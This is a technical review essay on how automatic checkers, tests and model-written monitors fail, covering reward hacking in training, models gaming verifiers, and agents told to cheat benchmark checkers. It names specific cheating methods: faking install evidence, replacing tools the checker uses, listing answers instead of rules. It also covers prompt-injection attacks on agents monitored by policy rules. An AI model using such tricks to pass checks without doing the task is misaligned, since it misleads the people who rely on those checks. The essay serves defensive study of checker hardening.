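Scoring patches on *held-out* tests, which the producer never uses, is faster than judging them by hand. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used this method on 998 faulty versions of six small C programs assigned in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers generated most of the other automatically, choosing inputs that exercised every branch of a reference solution.

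GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) tried to repair 778 of these programs using the instructor's tests, and each found a patch for nearly 60% of them. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests. For programs that had passed most of their tests before repair, the patches tended to break more held-out behaviour than they fixed.

One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed one of the six generated tests and one of the instructor's seven. GenProg used the generated tests to patch the program, making it return the third number in most cases where the second is smaller than the first. Only one generated test has a second number smaller than the first. Its inputs are 2, 0 and 1, so the third number is the median. The patched program passed all six generated tests but failed two of the instructor's, one more than before.

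Patches guided by the instructor's tests generally did much better on the generated tests than patches guided by the generated tests did on the instructor's. The generated tests exercised every branch of a *correct* program, but that doesn't show which wrong programs they would reject. A team that uses line or branch coverage to accept model-written tests has the same problem.

The students also overfitted, although they saw only how many tests passed, not the tests themselves. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference on the held-out tests between the students' final programs and the tools' patches. Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in tools that derive patches by solving logical constraints rather than by random search.

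### Errors the tests miss and errors the producer looks for

Developers now train language models in much the same way. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes many answers, an automatic checker marks them, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A wrong program may earn a reward because the model made an ordinary mistake that the tests happen to miss, or because training steered the model towards whatever the tests miss, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Better tests catch ordinary mistakes, but a model that has learned to exploit gaps may find another gap in the better tests.

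In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested what happens when a small model trains on a weak test suite. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 Python tasks for 400 steps. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from a separate suite of about 100 tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and then with two other small models.

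The weak tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang inspected all 2,821 programs from the first model that earned a reward but failed the larger suite. About 48% were definitely wrong, while in other cases the larger suite could be at fault. But the share of such programs started at its long-run level and did not grow during training. The programs looked like real attempts to solve the tasks, and the untrained model made the same errors. On held-out tasks, the copy trained on the larger suite did only 0.2 percentage points better. These results are consistent with a model making its usual mistakes on tests that don't catch them, though Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

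Zhang could also predict which tasks would produce the most wrongly rewarded code. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the larger suite. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of wrongly rewarded code each task produced in training.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models passed a checker without doing the task. The models were given a description of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and had to write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car." The checker tested whether the rule gave the right direction for the trains in the description. Instead of writing a rule, some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which was enough to pass. To detect this, the researchers renamed every train and car,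 left colours and other attributes unchanged, and ran the check again on the same answer, which still passes if it is a real rule but fails if it is a list of names.

Helff and colleagues found that older models, such as GPT-4o, never gave such a list, but the GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which had trained on automatic rewards, did. GPT-5-mini gave none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Together, all the models gave 40 lists on the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 on the harder half. Some of GPT-5's answers disguised the list in the syntax of a rule. Because these models differ in many ways besides their training, the researchers also trained two copies of one model, identical except for the checker. The gap between the scores before and after renaming opened midway through training and kept widening with the ordinary checker, but stayed near zero with the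 renaming checker.

Ordinary mistakes are present before training, take many forms and have some explanation other than passing the tests. Exploiting gaps in the tests increases with training or effort, and often produces output that has no use except to pass them. GenProg's search also exploited gaps, since it kept finding deletions simply because they passed.

### When the true score can be computed

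Zhang had to treat a larger test suite as the truth, although it contained errors. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using a task small enough for a program to calculate the exact score of every answer. In this task, an ordered list of rules decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The features allow 124,416 combinations. A model receives one decision and has to explain it by citing the features responsible. A program can try every combination to find every smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever values the other features take.

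Suppose a policy blocks a message because it is going outside the company *and* contains personal data. A perfect explanation cites just those two features. An explanation that cites all ten available features has a recall *R* of 1, since it includes everything relevant, but a precision *P* of only 2/10. Before small penalties for length and similar faults, the exact score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is 1/3 here. A simpler checker might only test whether the cited features are *sufficient* to settle the decision, and would give the padded explanation full marks.

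The researchers weakened the exact checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps, while the exact checker scored everything in the background. The model's true score on held-out policies started at 0.731. In the table, *selection error* is the chance that a checker gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error.

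| Checker that set the reward | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Are the cited features sufficient? | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only, no penalty for padding | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Is the allow/block decision right? | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Exact, but misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact, but cannot tell similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
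| Exact, but with one policy rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language model extracts the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

(Where two scores are given, they come from two random seeds.) In one run with the sufficiency checker, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its answers, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The recall-only checker also led to padding. With the checker that looked only at the decision, the model almost always decided correctly, so nearly every answer earned full marks and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

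The selection errors come from an audit that requires no training. A program writes explanations of known quality, and the researchers count how often each checker ranks a worse one higher. They also record whether the checker's scores are too high on average (*optimistic*) or too low. In the first set of runs, the loss in true score, measured against exact training, was roughly

β × (selection error) × (share of steps that taught the model anything),

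with β about 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The third factor does need a short pilot run.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted this formula after the runs it describes, so the replication is a better test. They rebuilt the experiment in other software and varied the model and the settings. The sufficiency checker did harm in all ten new runs, clearly in seven, and optimistic checkers again did more damage for a given selection error. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. A team can therefore use the audit to identify a dangerous checker, but not to predict how much damage it will do.

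The result for the missing rule may not carry over to a checker used as a gate. Training compares answers with one another, so a checker that gives the wrong scores but ranks the answers correctly does little harm there, whereas a gate has to get each yes-or-no decision right. A policy that lacks its most influential rule makes the wrong decision in 10.1% of the 124,416 cases.

### Attacking a checker before relying on it

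An audit like this requires answers of known quality. *Fuzzing* supplies them by automatically generating many awkward inputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote faulty and strict checkers for mathematics answers, structured commands to software tools, and short programs. A generator produced wrong answers of known kinds, such as a program that prints the expected text without computing it. The faulty checkers accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong commands and 56% of the wrong programs, while the strict checkers accepted none.

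That zero is weak evidence, because one person designed the faults, the attacks and the strict checkers. Ray claims it only for the generated cases. The step-by-step results are more useful because they show which repairs matter. The faulty mathematics checker accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 28, rejecting self-contradictory answers made no difference, and comparing numbers more strictly eliminated the remaining 28. Ray also ran a simple search for a wrong answer that the faulty checker would accept, using only the checker's verdicts. The search succeeded within two tries in 94 of 100 trials and within four in all of them, which shows on a small scale how repeated attempts can defeat a faulty check.

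Ray ran some of the same cases through existing open-source checkers. The mathematics checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and all 10 broke Ray's rule about marking the final answer. A stricter alternative accepted none of the 60, and both accepted all 40 correct answers. But the stricter checker could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify, so it might reject good answers in formats the sample didn't contain. A third checker, for structured commands, accepted none of 80 bad commands, but it couldn't read any of them. A false-acceptance rate is therefore hard to interpret without a count of the inputs the checker could read.

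Language models can also carry out these attacks. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to pass the checkers for 1,860 tasks without doing the tasks. The models couldn't see the checkers' code. The tasks came from five collections that developers use to test or train agents that work at the command line. The models succeeded in 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used collection, they succeeded in 47 of 89. A language model classified which passes were cheating, and the researchers found no mistakes when they reviewed the first 49 affected tasks by hand.

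Some attacks faked the evidence a check looked for, such as signs that a program was installed. Others replaced a tool the checker relied on, or wrote a setting in a form that a text search would find but the computer would ignore. A task often had several unrelated weaknesses, so blocking an attack on one could leave the others open.

### Whether the repairs held against stronger models

Zeng and colleagues then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, repair the checkers. They first moved each checker to a separate machine and copied across only the files it needed to examine, so that an agent could no longer tamper with the tests. PHP's test script lacked this separation in GenProg's experiments. They then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. In each round, one copy of the model read the checker's code and tried to cheat, and another copy patched any weakness the attack revealed.

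These patches are also safety artifacts written by an untrusted model, so they had to meet several requirements. A reviewing model rejected patches that weakened a check or changed the task. A patch also had to accept every known honest solution, and a fresh copy of the model had to solve the task without hints. These requirements mostly ensured that honest work would still pass, and only the next round of attacks could show whether the patch had closed the gap.

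The researchers tested the result with three stronger models. The table gives the share of attempts by Claude Opus 5 that succeeded on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Type of attempt | Original checkers | After isolation | After isolation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Cheating, without help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Cheating, with a list of known exploit types | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
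| Cheating, with the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

The repairs worked well against attackers who couldn't read the checker, but poorly against those who could. Given the checker's code and three tries at each task, Opus 5 still cheated successfully at least once in 71.6% of tasks on Terminal-Bench and 86.5% on a second collection, SETA. The figures were 61.8% and 82.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and 58.8% and 86.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models now exist and would presumably cheat successfully more often. GPT-5.6-Sol was both an attacker and the judge of which passes were cheating.

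On Terminal-Bench, no model's honest success rate fell by more than two percentage points. On SETA the rates fell by 4 to 8 points, with the largest drop for Gemini. The gate limited these losses. When Zeng and colleagues removed it, Opus 5's honest success rate on Terminal-Bench dropped to 71.2%, while cheating with the code fell only slightly further, to 57.5%. It was useful to check patches against both known and new honest solutions. In one task, a patch accepted all 11 known solutions but failed a new one, because the patched system no longer copied across a file that the new solution needed. Repairs cost about $1.50 per Terminal-Bench task in recorded model fees.

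### What each defence catches

| Defence | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Work that fits only the visible cases | Errors that both sets of tests overlook |
| Restating the task | Answers that depend on incidental details | Bad answers that survive the restatement |
| Isolating the checker | Tampering with tests and tools | Misleading work in the files the checker reads |
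| Fuzzing | Faults in the checker's own code | Kinds of wrong answer the generator doesn't produce |
| Repeated attack and repair | Gaps that earlier repairs leave or create | Attacks beyond the hardening model's ability |

Held-out tests have the longest record as a way to measure overfitting, but there is little evidence that they improve the producer. GenProg did not find better patches when given better tests, and Zhang's models barely improved. Measuring overfitting may still be enough for a gate, since its job is to keep bad work out.

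Restating the task has the cleanest experimental support, since Helff and colleagues changed only the checker and the shortcuts disappeared. It also takes little work and needs no answer key. But it catches only answers that depend on what the restatement changes. A model could describe each eastbound train by its exact combination of colours and lengths, and that answer would still pass after the trains were renamed, even though it is no more general than a list of names. The evidence from Helff and colleagues also comes from a single family of puzzles.

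Isolating the checker is the natural first step, because other repairs achieve little without it. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same rounds of repair without isolation, Opus 5's success rate with known exploit types was 82.0%, compared with 5.2% in the full system. But isolation alone barely hindered an attacker who had the checker's code, because it prevents tampering without strengthening weak tests.

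Repeated rounds also worked better than a single large repair. For comparison, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on each isolated checker and then repaired it once, under the same protections for honest work. Opus 5, given the code, still succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 63.1% after repeated rounds. Letting the weak attacker read the code made an even larger difference. When it couldn't, Opus 5 still succeeded in 91.2% of attempts after repeated rounds, so a team that hides its checker from the producer should still show it to its own attackers.

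A checker's error rate depends on who produced the work, so a team measuring that rate has to choose whose work to use. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared their checker for phone-assistant tasks with human labels on 450 agent runs. Of the runs the checker accepted, 99% were good according to those labels. Zeng and colleagues used other checkers in their audit and told the models to cheat, and the judge classed 75% of the passing runs as cheating.

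## Experiments on rules and monitors written by models

Rules and monitors act on a live system, so they can fail by letting a bad action through or blocking work that should go ahead. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured both kinds of failure in rules that a model wrote for AI customer-service agents.

Such an agent calls *tools*, small programs that do things like look up an order or cancel a flight. The company's policy is usually part of the agent's instructions, and nothing forces the agent to follow it. NOMOS turns the policy into rules, and a deterministic monitor checks each tool call against them before the call runs. If a rule blocks the call, the agent receives an error message that names the rule and can try something else.

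### Rules as data

A NOMOS rule has five fields: an identifier, a type, a list of tools, a condition, and the policy sentence it came from. A *forbidden* rule blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a *precondition* rule blocks them until the condition holds. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", for example, the model produced a forbidden rule that blocks the flight-update tool while the reservation is in basic economy. When information is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through and a precondition rule blocks it, so preconditions are the preferred type in NOMOS for anything that needs authorisation.

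The monitor takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If a malicious document causes the agent to conclude that "the user has approved this transfer", that conclusion has no effect on the monitor. A user's "yes" covers only one attempted change, so a retry needs a new "yes".

The model picks each rule's condition from a closed vocabulary and names the tools to block. People wrote the 34 conditions for three kinds of business, and the model cannot add its own. Each condition comes with a short program that evaluates it. Two tables list which tools can *clear* each condition (stop it from blocking) and which arguments it reads. The condition also determines the rule's type. In an earlier version, the model wrote rules freely, and some of them blocked exactly the cases the policy permitted. That error disappeared with the closed vocabulary.

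Because a rule consists of names from known lists, a program can check it in milliseconds by comparing sets of names, without a prover or second model. However, the model can't express a requirement that the vocabulary doesn't cover, and the vocabulary and the programs that evaluate it become part of the trusted base.

### The static pass, line by line

The model reads the policy five times and proposes candidate rules each time. NOMOS then puts every candidate through the same steps:

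1. Reject the candidate if its condition is not in the vocabulary.
2. Look up the rule's type and the program that evaluates its condition.
3. Reject the candidate if the condition needs a tool to clear it and this business has no such tool.
4. Remove any listed tool that does not exist. A rule for "all tools" survives only if its condition makes sense for every tool.
5. If the rule demands the user's confirmation, keep only the tools that change data.
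6. If the condition reads an argument, remove the tools that don't take that argument.
7. Remove any tool that can clear the condition.
8. Reject the candidate if no tools are left. Otherwise send it to a vote, which keeps what most of the five readings agree on.

Step 7 exists because of a faulty authentication rule that the model wrote. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation by finding their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocks all tools until the user is authenticated. That rule also blocked the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. Every conversation would have failed, even though the rule reads like a fair translation of the policy.

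The faulty rule passes the early steps because its condition is in the vocabulary, the shop has tools that can clear it, and it makes sense for every tool. Step 7 then removes the two lookup tools from the rule, and the final rule guards ten others. The repair keeps the sentence's requirement and removes only the part that made it impossible to satisfy.

### How many candidates were broken

More than a third of the airline candidates had a structural fault.

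| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool needed to clear its own condition | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Has a condition that no available tool can clear | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools when its condition doesn't suit them all | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

These counts may include duplicates, because the same rule can appear in several of the five readings. After merging and voting, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. No candidate was rejected for naming only nonexistent tools, so a check for invented names would have found nothing.

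A small model, with 26 billion parameters, wrote these rules, but a leading commercial model made some of the same mistakes. Six of the commercial model's 91 candidate rules for the airline read an argument that the tool they guarded didn't take. It also wrote a rule that required authentication for all 14 of the airline's tools. The airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have refused every call.

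Yu and colleagues froze a separate set of candidate rules and switched the checks off to see what would be deployed without them. With no checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. With all the checks on, every surviving rule could work. The second result is nearly automatic, because the researchers defined "could not work" by three of the faults that the checks remove. The first result is more informative because it shows that most of the unchecked rules were useless or harmful.

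### The fall in policy violations

Yu and colleagues ran the agent with and without the rules on τ²-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service conversations. They measured violations with separate human-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because scoring the monitor with its own rules would have been circular.

| | Calls that changed data | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
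| Airline, no monitor | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
| Airline, with monitor | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail, no monitor | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail, with monitor | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

On the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes under the monitor, but the share of conversations that succeeded without any measured violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. On the retail tasks, that share rose from 41.0% to 47.8% if the policy is read to require a separate "yes" for each change, but the gain is only 0.7 points if one "yes" can cover several announced changes.

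The hand-written rules also had gaps. The researchers had a second model judge 160 of the calls, and when both applied the same clauses, it agreed with the hand-written rules only about half the time, no better than chance. Most of the disagreements came from the second model's factual mistakes or from ambiguity in the policy, but three disagreements exposed real gaps in the hand-written retail rules, which had missed violations such as a refund sent to the wrong card. After the researchers added two rules to close these gaps, the retail violation rate with the monitor rose from 3.3% to the 6.9% in the table, because the model's rules didn't cover those clauses either. Violations of other clauses that both sets omit would still go uncounted.

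The basic-economy rule had a related problem. It blocked passengers from paying for a better cabin, which the airline's policy allows, because the same tool changes both cabins and flights. The rule passed every structural check. Comparing it with the hand-written rules didn't reveal the mistake, because the person who wrote those had made the same one. All 228 refusals that the model's airline rules made on the recorded conversations, including the wrong ones, were consistent with the hand-written rules.

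### Replaying old conversations

NOMOS looks for rules that are well-formed but wrong by running them on conversations recorded before the monitor existed. It uses only conversations in which the agent completed the task, and counts how often each rule would have blocked a call. This requires no new tests and no model.

NOMOS's best catch was a rule for a third business, a telephone company, whose policy says to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The model wrote a rule that blocks payment requests when the bill *is* overdue, which is the only time one should be sent. The rule passed every static check, but on replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. NOMOS flagged it because the agent had needed to send a payment request in about half of its successes.

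The model had attached the same condition to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of the 44 calls in the replay. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend removing a faulty pairing of rule and tool instead of the whole rule. They treat the second pairing as a correct constraint, but the lack of refusals shows only that it did no harm on these records.

The threshold for flagging a pairing is also less reliable than the example suggests. The researchers set it at 90% after seeing that the faulty rule refused 95.9% of calls. In the airline records, the rule that requires confirmation before a booking follows the policy, but it refused 5 of 6 calls (83.3%), mostly because the agent had reused an old "yes". With so few calls, the threshold could easily flag a sound rule, and it could also miss a bad one. Replay flagged nothing in the airline and retail sets, not even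 the rule that blocked cabin upgrades, so its only catch was the one during development.

### Two ways the checks fell short

NOMOS compares rules with one another to find contradictory demands on the same tool, but its deadlock check, step 7, looks at one rule at a time, so it can miss two harmless-looking rules that deadlock together. For example, a hospital's agent might be barred from opening a patient's chart until it has read the ward list, and from reading the ward list until it has opened a chart. Neither rule blocks the tool that clears its own condition, so both pass step 7, but the agent can never do either thing. Yu and colleagues built a two-rule file with this fault from NOMOS's own vocabulary, and it loaded with no reported problem. A program could check for this with little computation by starting with the tools that no rule blocks, adding those whose conditions the tools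 already included can clear, and repeating until nothing changes. If conditions stay cleared, any tool not included by the end is unreachable.

The other shortfall appeared in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the messages and files an agent reads. AgentDojo has no written policies, so the researchers wrote a page of policy for each of its four settings. For Slack, a workplace messaging service, the model wrote a rule forbidding actions when "the recipient is unknown" and applied it to the tools for posting in channels and adding members. Those tools have no "recipient" argument, and this version of NOMOS treats a condition on a missing argument as false. The rule therefore never blocked anything, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials.

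An extra check detects the mismatch and substitutes a broader condition, "the user did not name the target". With this change, no attacks succeeded, but the agent's success on ordinary Slack tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%, compared with 90.5% for an agent with no monitor. A typical Slack task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team. The user never names the link, so the agent has to find it by reading. It finds an attacker's link the same way, so the condition applies to both.

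In the banking tasks, users mostly name the person they want to pay or have paid them before, and the monitor reduced ordinary success much less. It fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, which could be due to chance with so few tasks. The monitor refused every payment to an attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent made an unwanted payment to someone already in the user's account history, which the policy allows.

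Yu and colleagues have published their rules and results but not the program, so outsiders can inspect the rules but can't rerun the compiler.

### Gates that prove, analyse or test the rules

NOMOS's checks take little compute because its rules are so limited in what they can express. Other projects let the model write more expressive rules, which they check with more powerful tools.

In *VeriGuard*, Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025) had a model write each policy as a Python function, and a contract stating what must be true before and after the function runs. The model also wrote tests. Once the function passed them, the verifier Nagini tried to prove that it met the contract, and the model revised its work after each failure. The researchers added these stages one at a time on a benchmark of attacks against agents. Attacks succeeded 53.5% of the time with no defence and about 10%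 of the time once the model had written a policy. The rate reached zero before the proof stage was added, so the benchmark could not show whether the proof improved security.

The proof also does not cover the function's inputs. While the agent is running, another model reads its messages and fills in the function's arguments, and if it misreads them, the proven function runs on false information. The model that writes the function also writes the contract, so Miculicich and colleagues say that users must confirm by hand that the contract reflects what they want.

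Two other groups used Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. Its analyser translates rules into formulas for an SMT solver and can compare two policies over every possible request. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had a model turn an 88-rule policy for a medical-records agent into Cedar. A deterministic critic rejected drafts with bad syntax, unknown names, contradictions or vacuous rules, and another model judged whether the meaning was right.

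They then replayed recorded runs of the agent. Depending on the setting, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues present this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than an earlier set of 23 hand-written rules. But half of the settings used ordinary tasks with no attacker, and in one of those the rules blocked all 89 runs in which the agent attempted a write. A policy that refused every write would have scored 100% in every setting. NOMOS treats frequent refusals in successful runs as a warning, whereas this study counts refusals as coverage. The study didn't measure how much useful work the agent could still do, so its figures don't show whether the policy is thorough or unusable. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

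Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, addressed this by checking whether a policy allows too little as well as whether it allows too much. Before the model writes a policy, the system builds a target from small statements that a reviewer approves one by one. A *floor* is a set of requests the policy must allow, and a *ceiling* limits what it may allow. If a draft breaks one of these limits, the analyser gives the model a specific request that the draft decides wrongly.

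The system finished 197 of 200 test cases with known correct policies. Every finished policy met its target, but 19 differed from the correct policy, and in all 19 the target was wrong. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow requests that it should have denied, so passing the check required a security hole. The system still produced 178 correct policies, compared with 132 when the same model wrote them directly.

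Vatsa and colleagues give an example of how a target can be wrong. A musician wants members of her band to be able to download her new album. If the vocabulary records only that a user's role is "band member", a member of *any* band can download it. The researchers point out that no later check can detect this error, because every later check uses the same vocabulary. Only the reviewer can catch it, and the study did not evaluate the system with human reviewers.

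A third approach tests the rules like ordinary software. In Yu and colleagues' ToolGuard, a model writes a guard program for each tool. The model also invents examples that obey and break the policy, and the system rewrites the guard until it passes tests based on those examples. Because the same model writes both, the guard and the examples can share a misreading of the policy. The developers scored the guards on 61 hand-written tests, a sensible precaution against this.

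*AgentSpec* (2025) describes a small language for rules that a monitor enforces while an agent runs, and examines how well a model can write them. For agents that control physical devices, Yu and colleagues report that the model's rules had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. Nearly everything the rules flagged was a real risk, so a check that looks only for false alarms would have approved them even though they missed about three risks in ten.

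In some projects, people review the rules before adopting them. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted rules in Lean for the same airline and retail tasks as NOMOS, plus tasks for a telephone company, and people corrected them by hand. The final 45 rules took up 583 lines, short enough to read in full. Two of them were still stricter than the policy, and the researchers separately counted the calls those two rules stopped.

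### Bug detectors that must tell a fault from its repair

A safety artifact can also look for faults in code before the code runs. In *KNighter* (2025), Yang, Zhao and colleagues had a model read past patches to the Linux kernel and write, for each one, a detector that searches code for the kind of mistake the patch fixed. They checked each detector on the code from before and after the patch. To pass, it had to give more warnings on the old version than on the repaired one, and fewer than 50 on the repaired one.

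One patch fixed code that called a memory allocation function and used the returned pointer without checking it. The function returns a null pointer if no memory is available. The model's detector follows each such pointer through the program and warns if the code uses it before checking it. The detector found three new bugs of this kind in the kernel.

The paired test is a good guard against vacuous detectors, because a detector fails it by never warning or by warning equally about both versions. The model had up to ten attempts to write a detector for each of 61 patches, and it produced one that passed for 39 of them. Of the 273 failed attempts, 173 produced detectors that gave no warning about either version.

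Yang and colleagues next ran the 39 detectors over the whole kernel. They kept a detector if it gave fewer than 20 warnings, or if a model that inspected five of its warnings found at most one false alarm. After some repairs, 37 met this standard, but 16 of them reported no bugs. The kernel may contain no other mistakes of those kinds, or the detectors may fit only the code they came from. Passing doesn't show which explanation is right, because a detector that gives no warnings passes automatically.

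A model classified 90 reports from the other 21 detectors as real bugs. People checked them and found that 61 were real, so 32.2% were false alarms. That rate is tolerable for a tool that reports to a developer, who loses some time on each false alarm, but it would be intolerable for a monitor that halts a system. With detectors from another 100 patches included, the project found 92 new bugs that had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years, and developers confirmed 77 of them.

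In *TyPatch*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) argue that KNighter gives the model too much to do. In one test, two models produced 20 plans for a detector, and every plan described the bug correctly. All 20 resulting detectors compiled, but only 2 could distinguish the buggy code from the repaired code. The models identified the bug but failed at the difficult programming needed to follow a pointer through a large program.

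TyPatch therefore has the model write only a rule, much as NOMOS does, and a shared program written by people does the rest. The rule is a small state machine. For the memory example, a pointer starts as "maybe empty", moves to "not empty" if the code checks it, and moves to "bug" if the code uses it before checking it. A deterministic checker confirms that the functions named in the rule appear in the source material, that the "bug" state is reachable, and that the listed events lead to it. These checks show that the rule is well-formed and can run, but not that it describes the mistake the patch fixed.

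The researchers compared the two systems on the same 38 patches, with the same models.

| | TyPatch, GPT-5.5 | KNighter, GPT-5.5 | TyPatch, DeepSeek-v4-pro | KNighter, DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with an accepted rule or detector | 31 | 27 | 25 | 23 |
| Text the model read and wrote (million tokens) | 0.85 | 7.28 | 0.98 | 9.88 |
| Reports | 4,584 | 4,804 | 1,735 | 2,178 |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 4.67% | 0.31% | 9.11% | 2.66% |

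TyPatch performed better and was much cheaper, though its own developers ran the comparison. KNighter did far worse here than in its original evaluation, where 68% of its reports were real bugs, probably mainly because the new comparison counts reports before a model has sorted them. If so, most of the earlier precision came from that sorting rather than from the deterministic test on the patch.

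In a larger run, three models wrote rules from 100 patches and found 559 distinct bugs, of which kernel developers have confirmed 121. Wang and colleagues also compared all 249 accepted rules with the patches they came from. In 13 cases the rule didn't match the patch, for instance because it followed the wrong object. Those 13 rules had passed every check, but only one of their 340 findings was a real bug. The 236 rules that matched their patches found all the other real bugs, but more than 90% of their reports were also false.

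## Proof checking in the Linux kernel

KNighter and TyPatch report suspected bugs in the Linux kernel to developers, who can ignore a false alarm. The kernel also supports *eBPF*, a successor to the kind of packet filter that Necula and Lee used in 1996. It lets users load small programs into the kernel to handle network traffic, enforce security rules or monitor performance. A built-in verifier must accept each program before it runs, and its decision is final. The verifier's checks do not depend on who or what wrote the program, so its record is evidence about checking untrusted code in general, including code from models. A timeline in the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Making Sense of State Pruning* (2025) starts with the verifier's first version in September 2014 and lists major additions up to September 2025.

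According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier simulates a program along every possible path, one instruction at a time, and records what each register could hold. If a program adds two pointers, for example, the verifier records the result as a plain number, which the program may not use as an address. An accepted program should access only permitted memory and always finish.

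### Two writes that fill an 800-byte buffer

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program stores two records, one after the other, in an 800-byte buffer. It calls a kernel function that writes the first record and returns its length, *s*. If *s* is negative, an error has occurred and the program stops. Otherwise it writes the second record starting at byte *s*, with a limit of 800 − *s* bytes. If the first record takes 300 bytes, for example, the second starts at byte 300 and can take up to 500. Whatever *s* is, the second write ends at or before byte *s* + (800 − *s*) = 800, the end of the buffer.

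For each number, the verifier records the range of possible values and which bits are certain, but not how the number depends on others. The starting point *s* lies between 0 and 800, and so does the length 800 − *s*. Adding the two ranges gives an end point between 0 and 1,600, so the verifier rejects the program. An end point of 1,600 is impossible, because the first record would have to be both 800 bytes long and empty. Rice's theorem means that some safe programs will always fail a check like this, but this one fails only because the verifier does not simplify *s* + (800 − *s*) to 800.

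It is hard to say how common such rejections are. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports from developers' forums, code repositories and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 rejections on a recent kernel. In 191 cases the fix was to change the program. In the other 44 the program's source was correct, and the fault lay with the compiler (18), the machine's set-up (14) or the verifier (12). The 12 may be an underestimate, because they dropped reports of programs that the recent kernel no longer rejected. They also classified each case by where the developer made the repair, so safe code rewritten to satisfy the verifier could count as a faulty program.

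The verifier's error messages also give little help in fixing a rejected program. One message covered nine kinds of mistake. Zheng and colleagues gave 75 rejected programs to language models, and the open model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 in one try from the verifier's log. It repaired 38 when given a report of where the program had lost the fact the verifier needed instead of the log. A repair counted only if the program also passed tests of its behaviour, because the verifier would accept a program that no longer did its job.

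### A proof from outside the kernel

Kernel developers can reduce false rejections by making the verifier's analysis more powerful. *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) does this for loops, which the verifier now explores one iteration at a time and may hit its limit of a million instructions in doing so. But every such addition makes some of the kernel's most security-sensitive code larger and harder to get right.

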